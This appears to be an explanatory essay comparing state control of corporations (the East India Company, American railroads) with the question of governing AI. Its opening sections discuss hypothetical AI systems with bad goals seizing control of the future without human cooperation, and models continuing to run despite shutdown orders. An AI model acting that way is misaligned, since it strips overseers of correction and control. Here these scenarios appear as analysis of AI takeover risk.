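# How states have reined in powerful corporations, and what that record says about governing AI

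## The argument from corporations, and the means by which states control them

Governments control powerful companies mainly by splitting them up, ordering them to behave differently, setting their prices, or taking them over. Over four centuries they have tried these methods on trading companies, railroads, oil and power companies, telephone networks and software firms. This record interests writers on artificial intelligence because large corporations pursue goals and can do things that no single person can, yet humans have kept them under some control. That might suggest that humans could also control highly capable AI. Some writers answer that the controls worked because companies needed human staff, paying customers and the protection of courts, and that an AI system might come to need none of these.

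Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, put the optimistic version as an objection. Her target is what she calls the basic case for existential risk from AI, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes the future out of human hands. She wrote it for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, and she complains that the basic case "proves too much about corporations". To show that an argument proves too much, one keeps its form, changes its subject, and arrives at a conclusion that hardly anybody accepts. Grace writes "corporation" where the original has "AI system". In outline:

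1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable.
2. What corporations aim at will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify a goal that captures what people value, and a bad goal, such as maximizing revenue and nothing else, can pay well for years before it does its damage.
3. Corporations with bad goals are capable of taking control of the future, either in one rapid stroke or by slowly accumulating power and resources, which their greater intelligence puts more within their reach than within the reach of people.

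Grace concedes that a couple of parts of the original case do not apply to companies. The case relies on machine learning, a training process that may give AI systems goals nobody intended, and companies go through nothing quite like it. The revenue example needed almost no change, because the original already describes an AI system whose sole objective is to maximize a company's revenue.

Applied to corporations, the argument implies that they will very likely ruin the world. Grace thinks this "does point at real issues with corporations", but issues that people and organized groups have been able to keep under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". She considers several reasons why companies might not have destroyed the world: they are made of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, or they are not smart enough, or not coherent enough. She replies that anyone who relies on one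 of these reasons has to include it in the argument about AI as well. If the reason is that companies are made of humans, step three has to be narrowed to something like the claim that systems with bad goals can take control of the future *if they do not need the cooperation of people who could refuse it*. Somebody then has to show separately that AI systems will meet that condition.

This is a modest result. Grace has found a missing premise, which is different from showing that the premise is false, and she still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not one she sees how to think overwhelmingly likely. Her three candidate reasons also point in quite different directions. If companies have stayed within bounds because they are slow-witted, or because their divisions pull against one another, then their history offers little comfort about an AI system that is neither.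 If they have stayed within bounds because governments could reach them through people and things they needed, then historians can check which needs mattered, and one can ask whether AI shares them. (*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, objects that the comparison should be with governments, the most powerful human organizations.)

### Controlling the company and controlling the system

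People draw two conclusions about AI from the corporate record, often together. One is that states can control AI companies, which build or run the models. The other is that humans can control AI systems, the models themselves. The record applies fairly directly to AI companies, because they are legally ordinary companies with directors, bank accounts and rented offices, but it applies to AI systems only by analogy.

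Suppose a court orders a company to shut down a model, and the directors want to obey. Whether the model then stops running everywhere is an engineering question that legal authority over the directors cannot settle. Conversely, a company might fully control its models but be so rich and well connected that no government dares to act against it. That would be a familiar problem of corporate power, but not the one Grace is writing about.

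Elsewhere in the same essay, Grace gives a reason to think AI systems might be weaker than companies. They may not hold property, vote or get paid, and if their owners collect the proceeds of their work, they have no obvious way to build up wealth. She does worry, though, that persuasive systems might talk people into handing over power. Her reasoning seems right, but a lack of property could also make AI systems harder for a state to control. A state controls a company largely by threatening things the company has. An AI system with no property has nothing for a court to seize, so any threat has to be directed at its owner or the machines it runs on.

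### What a corporation is in law

A corporation exists because a public authority has created it. The political theorist David Ciepley (2019) recounts in *Wayward Leviathans* that, until the mid-nineteenth century, founders in Britain had to obtain a charter from the Crown or, after 1688, from Parliament, while founders in the United States applied to a state legislature or to Congress. The charter named a purpose, usually one with a clear public benefit, such as a canal or a bank. Courts could strike down whatever the company did outside that purpose, and a company chartered to build a bridge could lose its charter and cease to exist if it never started work. Ciepley calls the corporation "a leviathan on a leash", though he admits in a footnote that legislatures and attorneys general were often careless about exercising this control.

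Incorporation is now mostly paperwork. Delaware is the legal home of 67.7% of Fortune 500 companies, according to the state's page *Facts and Myths*. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, anyone can form a corporation by filing a certificate, which does not have to state a purpose more specific than "any lawful act or activity". The charter still gives the state some power over the company. If the attorney general asks, the Court of Chancery can revoke it for what the Code calls "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, and can appoint receivers to wind up the business.

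The legislature can also change the terms of a charter, though its power to do so was once in doubt. In 1819 the US Supreme Court decided in the Dartmouth College case that a charter was a contract which a state could not undo on its own. *Corporations and American Democracy* (Lamoreaux and Novak, 2017) describes how legislatures soon began putting clauses into new charters that reserved a right to impose new rules later. Delaware has one such clause for every company. It lets the legislature amend or repeal the corporation law "at the pleasure of the General Assembly" and makes that law part of every charter (FindLaw, *Reserved power of State to amend or repeal chapter*).

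The charter creates a legal person, separate from the investors, that owns the assets, makes the contracts, and sues and is sued in its own name. Chief Justice John Marshall, in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, called it "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) warns that earlier scholars found "talismanic meaning" in the passage, so what a corporation can and cannot do is a safer guide. It cannot itself sign a paper or appear in a witness box, so it acts through a board. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being, so a judge who wants something from a company always has somebody to summon. An AI system could not lawfully sit on a Delaware board, even if it did most of the board's thinking.

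Under limited liability, if a company cannot pay its debts, its creditors cannot pursue the stockholders' own savings, except where stockholders are liable for their own acts. The legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman named the matching protection for the company "entity shielding". Ciepley explains in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* that a stockholder's personal creditors can take the stock but cannot pull assets out of the firm. Together the two rules let a company raise money from thousands of strangers and keep it for generations. Legislatures can attach conditions to such a valuable privilege, and at first they attached many. Lamoreaux and Novak describe nineteenth-century incorporation laws that capped a company's capital or its debts, limited its life to 20 or 40 years, or made stockholders liable for unpaid wages.

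States also control corporations through their property. A company owns a warehouse in the sense that courts will order intruders out and police will carry out the order. The company has no body with which to hold the warehouse itself. The courts that enforce its title can also freeze its accounts, collect a fine from them, or transfer its assets to someone else.

Many economists and lawyers would resist this emphasis on the state. An influential view since the 1970s holds that a corporation is a bundle of private contracts among investors, managers, workers and suppliers. Ciepley (2013), in *Beyond Public and Private*, argues that this view is wrong because government grants both the corporation's legal personhood and the authority of those who govern it. The best evidence for his position seems to be entity shielding, which protects a firm's assets from its investors' personal creditors.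 Investors can agree among themselves to leave their money in the firm, but their agreement cannot bind creditors who never signed it. The dispute matters less to the question of control than it might seem, though, because even a bundle of contracts is worth little where no court will enforce them.

The charter is the easiest of these controls to escape, because founders can incorporate under a more lenient government. American states competed for incorporation fees from the late nineteenth century on, and Ciepley describes the result as a race to the bottom. Lamoreaux and Novak think the race was less extreme than its reputation suggests, because states kept regulating what out-of-state companies did inside their borders. Delaware's page gives the hypothetical example of a company that runs mines in ten other states and has to obey the mining laws of all ten. A charter also didn't exempt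 a company from laws passed after it. In 1855 Vermont's chief justice, Isaac Redfield, rejected a railroad's claim that its 1843 charter freed it from a later statute on fences and cattle guards. By the early twentieth century American governments were relying less on the terms of charters and more on commissions, antitrust law and taxes.

### Four means of control

A *breakup* is a court or government order that splits one company into several independent ones. Lawyers call it a structural remedy. The parent may sell a division to an outsider, or it may give its own stockholders shares in each of the new companies, as Standard Oil did in 1911. Breakups appeal to states because they can then largely step back and rely on competition. However, someone has to decide how to divide the company, and when stockholders receive shares in every new company, the same people own all of them at first.

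A *conduct remedy* leaves the company intact but forbids or requires particular behaviour. A judge might order a company to license its patents, or to serve rivals on the same terms as its own subsidiaries. Many conduct remedies, and some breakups, take the form of a consent decree, a settlement between government and company that a court enforces as its own order. Someone has to watch for breaches for as long as the order lasts, and the company usually knows more about its own business than whoever is monitoring it.

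*Rate regulation* is control by a public commission of the prices a company may charge. Governments have used it mainly for natural monopolies, markets that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several, such as local electricity distribution. There a breakup would only raise costs. In the traditional method the commission works out how much revenue the company needs:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)

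Suppose an electric company has operating costs of $60 million a year and $500 million invested. If the commission permits an 8% return on that investment, the company may collect $60 million plus $40 million, or $100 million. If it sells a billion kilowatt-hours, that comes to ten cents each. Every number in this calculation is open to argument, and much of the information comes from the company. The commission may also end up serving the industry it was set up to control, which is known as regulatory capture.

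*Nationalization* is the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership, with or without compensation. It is the most drastic of the four, though it often changes daily operations less than one would expect, since the same engineers may keep running the same machines. It works best on assets that cannot be moved, such as an oil field, which a government can take over by decree. Even then, the government cannot stop the engineers from resigning or make foreign customers buy the oil.

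All four means of control change who owns a company, what it may do or what it may charge, but none acts directly on what the company has made.

### Dependences

A court order transfers a company's property because bank clerks, registrars, employees and, ultimately, police officers act on it, and because the company cannot manage without them. Here, a *dependence* is something a company cannot do without and others can withhold. Air is not a dependence, because nobody is in a position to withhold it. A supplier can refuse to deliver, but this is little threat to a company that can easily buy the same goods elsewhere.

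Six dependences matter most for the history of corporate control:

- Staff, who can strike, resign, testify, or quietly decline to do as they are told.
- Customers, who can stop paying, provided they have somewhere else to go. Monopoly weakens this hold.
- Capital, which investors and lenders can refuse.
- Legal rights, including charters, patents, licences and enforceable contracts, all of which legislatures and courts can withdraw or narrow.
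- Physical supplies such as land, fuel, equipment and electricity, which whoever controls the source can cut off.
- Armed protection from police, an army or a navy. A company with soldiers of its own needs less of it.

States and the companies they are supposed to control usually need each other. Governments want taxes, loans and working services, and companies have used this to bargain. The Bank of England, chartered in 1694, soon defeated an attempt to set up a competitor and, as Lamoreaux and Novak note, obtained an explicit monopoly on banking in exchange for large loans to the government. A company's dependence on the state gives the state less control than it appears to if the state can't exploit that dependence without hurting itself.

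Five questions bring out how far dependences did the work in any particular case:

1. What did the company depend on?
2. Who could withhold it?
3. How long did it take to bring the company under control?
4. What harm came first?
5. What changed afterwards?

The question about harm may matter most for AI. If a company overcharges its customers for twenty years before a government acts, the customers are poorer, but the government can still stop the overcharging. Slow control can still work as long as the harm leaves people able to respond. The harm in the third step of the basic case would remove that ability entirely.

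## The East India Company and Parliament, 1600 to 1874

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants with a royal charter to trade in Asia, and it came to rule most of India. By 1857 it employed around 45,000 British soldiers and more than 230,000 Indian ones, according to World History Encyclopedia. It had given up trade more than twenty years earlier and was funded by taxes. Parliament brought the company under control in stages over some ninety years and then abolished it, even though a company with its own army, revenue and territory should be about as hard to control as any. The people the company harmed most had very little part in controlling or abolishing it.

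### An insecure monopoly

Elizabeth I's charter gave the company a monopoly on English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan, but she or her successors could void it on two years' notice. The economist Dan Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, traces how the Crown, and later Parliament, exploited this weakness by licensing rivals to trade in the company's territory and by taking money from the company for leaving it alone.

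James I licensed a rival expedition in 1604. In 1617, as king of Scotland, he chartered a Scottish East India Company, and the English company had to help buy out its licence. In 1641 Charles I, short of money in his quarrel with Parliament, took the company's stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan. The company got back about half. In 1697 William III needed money for a war with France, and the company offered to lend him £500,000 at 4% interest. A rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8% in return for the exclusive right to the trade. King and Parliament accepted the larger offer. The old company survived only by merging with the new one, and as the merger neared completion in 1709 Queen Anne's government demanded another loan of £1.2 million, free of interest.

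Bogart also tested whether the company's fortunes followed party politics. He searched the biographies of every MP of the period and counted, session by session, those who spoke or acted for or against the company. In the Parliament of 1690 to 1695, Tories had a slight majority and made up 59% of the company's defenders and 24% of its opponents. From 1695 to 1700, Whigs were in control and made up 23% of its defenders and 62% of its opponents. The company lost its monopoly under the Whigs and agreed to the merger once the Tories were back in power. The numbers are small, with only 57 entries for the Whig years, and Bogart also considers the government's finances important. In 1697 the deficit was 1.4 times tax revenue, and a government in less trouble might have settled for the smaller loan.

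After 1744, when the company lent George II £1 million, governments waited for each charter to expire before they renegotiated it. Bogart attributes this to the long Whig supremacy and the growth of public borrowing, which gave ministers another source of emergency loans. For the previous century and a half, English rulers had been able to ruin the company, and they had used this power to raise money, never to change how the company behaved in Asia.

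The company had weapons from early on. Bogart (2015), a working paper, argues that English traders needed armed ships and forts because Portuguese and Dutch traders used force, and that no single merchant would pay for forts that protected all his competitors.

### Bengal

Until the 1750s Indian rulers could also check the company by taxing its trade or attacking its bases. In 1756 the Nawab of Bengal, who governed the province under the Mughal emperor, captured the company's settlement at Calcutta. The following year company troops under Robert Clive defeated him at Plassey. A further victory left no authority in Bengal that could withhold anything the company needed, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the province's taxes.

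Tax collection rose from £606,000 in the year before the grant to £2.5 million two years later, according to Nick Robins's history *The Corporation That Changed the World* (2012). Robins is a critic of the company and worked in socially responsible investment. Shipments of silver to Bengal, which had paid for the company's purchases there, stopped in 1766.

The directors in London could not control even their own staff. They banned private dealing in Bengal's internal trade, but Clive and the company's council at Calcutta set up a monopoly of salt, betel nut and tobacco for their own profit. The directors forbade it in 1766, but the council did not close it until September 1768. Even if the directors had fully obeyed the government, the government would still have needed a way to control the company's staff in Calcutta. Similarly, a government with authority over an AI company's board would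 still need a way to control the company's staff.

From August 1769 the monsoon failed in Bengal for six months. A rupee bought 240 pounds of rice at the start of the famine and about six pounds in June 1770. Mughal governments had responded to earlier famines by stopping grain exports, controlling prices, reducing taxes and giving out food. The company spent 90,000 rupees on relief, about 0.5 percent of a year's revenue, and went on collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, by then the company's governor in Bengal, told the directors in 1772 that revenue had held up "owing to its being violently kept up to its former standard". Robins describes how the company sent troops to imprison one local ruler, Rajah Budhmal, who had pleaded that he could not pay because of the famine.

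Robins also accuses company men of buying up rice and selling it at famine prices. His evidence for this comes partly from a letter in a London magazine signed only "J.C." The evidence on taxes comes from the company's own correspondence and is harder to dispute. Nobody knows how many people died. Hastings estimated 10 million, perhaps a third of the population, while the historian Rajat Datta has more recently suggested 1.2 million. The drought would probably have killed people under any government, so even a reliable total would not show how many deaths the company caused.

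The people of Bengal had almost no leverage over the company. They paid it taxes, which soldiers could collect by force, so they could not take their money elsewhere as customers can. They had no shares in the company and no votes in Britain. Peasants complained to the Nawab, who still had a nominal role in governing, that the English had taken all the rice. Robins writes that the members of the Calcutta council laughed at the complaint and threw it out.

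By the lowest estimate, the Bengal famine of 1770 killed more than a million people, yet the company's tax receipts barely suffered. American colonists were much more able to hurt the company's income, because they could drink tea smuggled from Amsterdam instead. When they boycotted the company's tea over a British duty, legal imports fell from 869,000 pounds of tea in 1768 to 108,000 pounds in 1770. The colonists were angrier with Parliament than with the company, but their boycott left 18 million pounds of tea unsold in London and helped to push the company towards insolvency.

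### The loan of 1773

The British government also had a stake in Bengal's taxes. Prakash Chandra (1932) recounts in *The Relations between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* that from 1767 the company had to pay the state £400,000 a year to keep its territorial revenues. Parliament limited its dividend at the same time. The arrangement was in force throughout the famine, so the only body that could have restrained the company was taking a share of those revenues.

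News of the famine reached London in December 1770 and caused outrage. In March 1771, while reports of the famine were appearing in the London press, the company's directors raised the dividend to 12.5%. The House of Commons set up a committee of inquiry in April 1772, before the company's finances collapsed, but it was the collapse that forced the directors to accept terms. Company staff in Bengal had been lending the company their private fortunes in exchange for bills payable in London. The historian H. V. Bowen (2009) reports in *The East India Company crisis of 1772* that the bills the company was liable to honour rose from £296,562 in 1770–71 to £1,577,959 a year later. In June 1772 a banking crisis made credit scarce across Europe. By August the directors were secretly telling ministers that they needed at least £1 million.

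In 1773 the prime minister, Lord North, arranged a loan of £1.4 million and capped dividends at 6% until the company had repaid it. The Regulating Act of the same year changed how the company governed itself:

- A shareholder now needed £1,000 of stock to vote instead of £500, which disenfranchised 1,246 of 2,153 shareholders.
- Directors served for four years instead of one.
- A governor-general and a council of four, whose first members Parliament named, took charge in Bengal and had authority over the company's other Indian territories.
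- The directors had to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue and about civil and military affairs.
- Company officers could no longer accept presents.

Parliament also provided for a royal court at Calcutta. None of these measures lowered Bengal's taxes or provided for the next famine. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes the loan as an exchange for recognition of the state's ultimate authority over the territories. But in Chandra's account of the debates, North asserted that the territories belonged to the state, then dropped the question after Edmund Burke and others opposed him in defence of the company's charter rights.

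The measures passed even though many MPs had a financial stake in the company. World History Encyclopedia puts the share of MPs who worked for the company or held its stock in the 1770s at 23%, and Open's *The First Predator* describes nearly a quarter as stockholders. But stockholders did not always support the directors. Many MPs had lost money when the shares fell, and Robins counts them among the company's angriest critics. Others resented the fortunes of returning company men, who were buying country houses and seats in Parliament. Few MPs knew much about India. Bowen (2009) notes in *The policy-makers* that only nineteen of those elected in 1768 had been there, seven of them company directors.

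The company also needed too much from Britain to refuse Parliament. It relied on a charter for its monopoly, on London lenders to stay solvent, and partly on the Royal Navy and regiments hired from the British army for its conquests. Its directors, warehouses and auctions were all in London, and its own army was in India, where it could not protect them from Parliament.

### The Board of Control

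The new arrangements worked badly. Ministers saw the letters that arrived from India, but until 1781 they had no right to see the replies before the directors sent them. Hastings, now governor-general, quarrelled with his council. When the Commons resolved that he should come home, the directors agreed, but the shareholders kept him in office.

In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed to transfer the government of India from the Company's directors and shareholders to seven commissioners chosen by Parliament. Burke, who had defended the Company's charter ten years earlier, helped write the bill. The Bank of England and other corporations opposed it because they feared for their own charters. Critics also feared what ministers would do with the jobs and money of India. In 1759 the elder William Pitt had hesitated over Clive's proposal that the Crown take over Bengal, because so much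 extra revenue might make the Crown a danger to liberty at home. Fox's bill passed the Commons by large majorities, but George III intervened to defeat it in the House of Lords and then dismissed the government.

The younger William Pitt replaced Fox's government and negotiated with the company. His India Act of 1784 followed the main lines of a resolution that the shareholders themselves had passed that January. It created a Board of Control with six members, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer, and gave it authority over the civil government, armed forces and revenues of British India. Chandra describes how the Board exercised this authority:

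1. The directors drafted a letter of instructions to India and submitted it to the Board.
2. Within fourteen days the Board returned it, either approved or with alterations and reasons.
3. The directors had to send the letter as the Board had left it.
4. If the Board wanted a letter on some subject and the directors produced none within fourteen days, the Board could write it and order them to send it.

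Orders about war and peace went through a Secret Committee of three directors, which they could not disclose to the other directors. The directors kept control of commerce and most appointments, which were worth a great deal to them. If they thought an order from the Board was really about trade, they could appeal to the king and his council. Shareholders could no longer overturn a decision the Board had approved, so they could not repeat their defence of Hastings.

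Lord Curzon, a later viceroy, thought a committee of lunatics could hardly have designed a worse system, and Pitt himself called it "a choice of inconveniences". But it lasted with few changes until 1858. Ministers lacked the knowledge to run India, and MPs did not trust ministers with the patronage, so the Act gave the government a veto and left the work to the company's clerks.

The Act didn't stop the company from expanding. It declared wars of conquest repugnant to the honour and policy of the nation, and forbade the governor-general to start one without the directors' consent, except in an emergency. But by 1856 the company or its allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. Ministers may have been unable to restrain governors-general who were months away by sea, or may have had little desire to.

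### The end of the trade and the end of the company

In the 1780s and 1790s the government needed the company almost as much as the company needed it. The company paid for the army that defended India against France, and in 1790 it had 69 MPs, about one in eight. In 1793 it kept its monopoly for another twenty years in exchange for carrying at least 3,000 tons of British manufactures a year.

By 1813 the company was more vulnerable. Manufacturers and merchants, led by Manchester and Liverpool, sent Parliament 130 petitions for open trade. Customs duties on the company's goods other than tea, most of which came from India, had fallen from 2.9% of government revenue in 1799 to 0.2% in 1810. In May 1812 an assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and an election followed. The share of company MPs who sided with the government fell from 57% to 28%. In 1813 Parliament opened the India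 trade to other merchants but let the company keep its monopoly on trade with China, whose tea still brought in large revenues, until 1833.

Bogart treats the assassination as one of the causes. It probably affected the timing more than the outcome, because officials had already turned towards free trade and the northern towns were still growing. By 1818 two-thirds of the company's MPs supported the government again, but the India monopoly did not return.

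After 1833 the company no longer traded, but it governed India under the Board's direction and paid its shareholders dividends. Indians had one source of power over it, because they made up most of its army. In 1857 many of these soldiers mutinied, civilians and several princes joined them, and the rebels took Delhi. The company's army, helped by 40,000 troops from Britain, put down the revolt with great brutality. In August 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and armed forces to the Crown. The rebels had shown that the company could not rule without its Indian soldiers, but they had no say in who replaced it. Shareholders went on receiving dividends until Parliament dissolved the company in 1874.

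### After 1858

A secretary of state in London now ruled India, answering to Parliament and taking advice from a council appointed by the Crown. This settled the old British worry about a private company ruling an empire, but it gave Indians no vote in choosing the minister or the Parliament that supervised him.

Famine is one measure of whether they were better off. *East India company, famine and ecological conditions in eighteenth century Bengal* cites an official count of twelve famines and four severe scarcities in Bengal between 1765 and 1858. Famines continued under the Crown, including one in the 1870s that a contemporary, Cornelius Walford, thought had killed 10 million people.

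Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023) argues that extreme drought set off the late nineteenth-century famines and that droughts stopped causing mass deaths after 1900. Jason Hickel, in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, replies that any lessons the government learned would not excuse the policies that caused those famines, and that average death rates were higher in the 1900s and 1910s than in the 1880s. He also points to the Bengal famine of 1943, in which more than two million people died, according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*.

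Even on the more favourable account, droughts continued to cause mass deaths for about forty years after the Crown took over in 1858. For Indians, the change seems to have moved power to the British state much more than it restrained that power. Indians still could not dismiss the people who governed them, although the British state now could.

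## American railroads and the first regulatory commissions, 1870 to 1920

In the 1870s, American railroads overcharged farmers. Unlike the people the East India Company taxed, these farmers could vote, and they won laws against the railroads within a few years of organizing. The railroads fought those laws in legislatures and courts for three decades. Congress created a federal commission to supervise the railroads in 1887, but the commission could not replace an unreasonable freight rate with a lower one until 1906. The commission became the model for many later American regulators. Economists still disagree about whether it mainly protected shippers or railroads.

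### One railroad per town

Companies built most of the American rail network between 1840 and 1890, and they needed governments' help to do it. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll 1994) describes how the federal government gave away land, often more than the tracks required, while states chose routes and used their legal powers to take private land along them. Towns competed for a station by offering subsidies and tax relief, and some promised more than they could afford. Once the tracks were down, towns depended on the railroads more than the railroads depended on them, because a railroad already had its land and a town with only one railroad had no other cheap way to get its grain to market.

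Grain shippers in the large midwestern cities could choose among several railroads to the East Coast, or use barges when the waterways were open. Most rural communities had a single railroad and no navigable water. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886) involved a typical result of this difference. The Wabash company charged 25 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Gilman, Illinois, to New York City, but only 15 cents from Peoria, 86 miles farther away. Peoria's rate was probably lower because the city was a river port with several railroads.

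Railroads also gave large customers secret rebates, refunding part of the published rate. Standard Oil was the most notorious recipient. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* notes that farmers shipped too little to bargain for rebates.

Some economists at the time defended the unequal rates. The Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2015) recounts the argument that Frank Taussig of Harvard made in 1891. Most of a railroad's costs, such as its track, barely change with how much any one customer ships. Where railroads compete, they will carry goods for anything above the small extra cost of carrying them, so customers without an alternative end up paying for most of the track. Taussig thought this was efficient because it kept traffic on the line that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. By this reasoning, a high rate at Gilman does not prove that the railroad was making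 a monopoly profit, since proving that would require comparing its total revenue with its total costs. But a farmer at Gilman could not see the railroad's books, and could not take his business elsewhere if its total revenue was excessive.

### The Granger laws

Some early charters had capped freight rates, but the caps dated from the 1850s and became useless as the cost of shipping fell. Shippers could also sue over unjustified differences in rates, usually in their own county courthouse. From 1863, Congress and the Supreme Court moved most lawsuits against railroads into federal courts. Kanazawa and Noll point out that the nearest federal court was usually far from the farm, in the state capital, and that its judge and jury were less likely to sympathize with a farmer.

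Farmers turned to their state legislatures to regulate the railroads. Their best-known organization, the Patrons of Husbandry, or Grangers, began as a social and educational society. Illinois's 1870 constitution required the legislature to regulate railroads and grain warehouses. Citizens voted on this separately from the rest of the document, and rural voters overwhelmingly approved. Support was weaker in counties still without a railroad, where some people apparently feared that regulation would keep railroads away. By 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin had "Granger laws", which typically capped rates and limited how much a railroad could vary its prices between customers.

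The railroads replied that the laws confiscated their investment and would stop them from building new lines. This argument succeeded in three of the four states. Minnesota gave a board the power to set maximum rates in 1874, then replaced it a year later with a single commissioner who could only inspect the railroads' books and report to the governor. Wisconsin repealed its law in 1876. The Grange, the farmers' organization, was also shrinking. In Illinois, the number of local granges per 100,000 people in the farm population fell from 377 in January 1875 to 157 eighteen months later. Illinois still kept its law, and Kanazawa and Noll find no sign that regulation slowed railroad construction.

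Railroads and warehouse owners also went to court. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), was about the grain elevators at Chicago, through which most of the region's grain had to pass. Nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators, and every January they published the prices that they had agreed on. Illinois had fined one of these firms, Munn & Scott, $100 for operating without a licence. The firm had also charged more than the legal maximum of two cents a bushel for the first thirty days of storage. It argued that the law deprived it of property without due process. Chief Justice Morrison Waite rejected this argument. He cited an old English doctrine that owners who put their property to a use that affects the whole community must accept public control of that use, and wrote that the elevators stood in "the very gateway of commerce".

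In several railroad cases decided at the same time, the Court held that a state could regulate a railroad unless the railroad's charter specifically exempted it. This greatly reduced the protection railroads had hoped to get from the Dartmouth College decision. It was also less new than the railroads claimed, since states had long regulated turnpikes, bridges and ferries (Phenomenal World, 2025).

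The states lost much of this power nine years later. In the Wabash case, Illinois tried to penalize the railroad for the rates from Gilman and Peoria. The Supreme Court held that only Congress could regulate a shipment to another state, including the part of the journey inside Illinois. The state could still regulate trips that began and ended within its borders, but much of the Midwest's grain went to the East Coast.

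### A commission without the power to set rates

Congress had been arguing about railroads since 1874. Poole and Rosenthal (1994), in *Congress and Railroad Regulation*, describe the options it considered, which included a commission to set maximum rates and a ban on particular practices that shippers could enforce in court. In 1884 Republicans nearly killed one House bill by attaching an amendment on racial discrimination. The House leaned towards rural shippers and the Senate towards the railroads, but after the Wabash decision they agreed on a compromise within six weeks. The Interstate Commerce Act became law on 4 February 1887. Its main rules were:

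- Rates had to be "reasonable and just".
- A railroad could not give one customer a special rate or rebate that it did not give to others in the same position.
- It could not charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions".
- Competing railroads could not form pools, which were agreements to share out traffic or earnings.
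- Railroads had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice of any increase.

Offenders faced a fine of up to $5,000. The Act also created the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission. No more than three members could belong to one party, and none could own railroad shares or bonds. The commission could summon witnesses and demand documents. But the Act did not expressly authorize the commission to set rates, and a railroad could ignore an order until a federal court enforced it.

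Federal courts seldom enforced the Interstate Commerce Commission's orders on railroad rates. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set future rates. It also ruled that competition at the more distant town could exempt a railroad from the ban on charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same line. That competition was usually the reason for the unequal rates. Hugo Meyer, a Chicago economist who opposed giving the commission more power, reported in 1905 that railroads had won 32 of the 35 federal court cases over rate orders they had disobeyed.

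Judges also began to supervise the rates that states set. An 1890 decision required courts to review whether those rates were reasonable. The U.S. Supreme Court explicitly stood by *Munn* in 1892, when it upheld New York's cap on grain elevator charges, so Oxford University Press (2013) overstates the change in saying that the 1890 decision "practically overruled" *Munn*. Legislatures could still cap prices, but judges now made the final decision on how low the cap could go. In 1898 the Court held that regulated prices must allow a company to earn a competitive return on reasonable investments, and regulators later built this principle into their rate formulas.

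In 1904, President Theodore Roosevelt's administration won its case against Northern Securities, a holding company that controlled competing railroads. After winning the election that year, Roosevelt made a stronger commission one of his main aims. The Hepburn Act, which passed almost unanimously in June 1906, allowed the commission to declare an existing rate unreasonable and prescribe a new one. By then, public feeling against the railroads was so strong that taking their side was risky. Regulation describes how a senator and a member of the commission suggested that railroad money lay behind Meyer's views. Meyer left for Australia in 1907 and never held a university post again.

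The government went much further during the First World War. In December 1917, with loaded freight cars backed up around the eastern ports, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads. The owners kept their shares, and the government paid them rent based on the railroads' average earnings over three earlier years. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the lines as a single system and raised wages and freight rates. Rail unions wanted the government to keep the railroads permanently, but Congress returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920.

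A federal agency did not gain the power to lower railroad rates until more than thirty years after the first Granger laws, yet Wilson took over the whole industry within days. A wartime statute gave him the authority, and the railroads could not move their tracks out of reach. The owners' guaranteed income probably mattered as much, because it gave them little reason to resist, whereas the Hepburn Act had threatened their profits.

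### Why lawsuits gave way to regulation

Americans could already sue a railroad that injured or cheated them. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) argues that they wanted regulators as well because large companies had become able to defeat lawsuits. In 1866, for example, New York's highest court ruled that a railroad that started a fire owed damages only for the adjacent house, even if the fire had destroyed others. When a worker died in an industrial accident, the family received about eight months' pay on average, and around 40% of families received nothing. Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould each acquired friendly judges while fighting for control of the Erie Railroad. Gould finally won by paying larger bribes to more New York legislators.

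Some of this evidence comes from campaigning journalists. Courts can also favour business without being bribed. Glaeser and Shleifer treat bribery, intimidation, delay and superior lawyers alike because their argument depends only on what it costs a company to escape punishment.

Their model starts with a firm of size S that can take a precaution, such as fitting better brakes. The precaution costs C for each unit of size, so it costs the whole firm S × C. It reduces the probability of an accident from P₁ to P₂. The state can encourage it in three ways:

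- Under *strict liability*, the firm pays a fine after any accident.
- Under *negligence*, it pays after an accident only if it did not take the precaution.
- Under *regulation*, an inspector fines the firm for lacking the precaution, whether or not an accident has happened. The inspector notices with probability p.

A firm will take the precaution if the fines it expects to avoid are larger than the cost. Under strict liability, even a careful firm sometimes has an accident and pays, so the precaution only reduces its chance of a fine from P₁ to P₂. Under negligence the precaution removes a chance P₁ of paying, and under regulation it removes a chance p. The smallest fines that work, for each unit of size, are therefore:

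strict liability: C / (P₁ − P₂)

negligence: C / P₁

regulation: C / p

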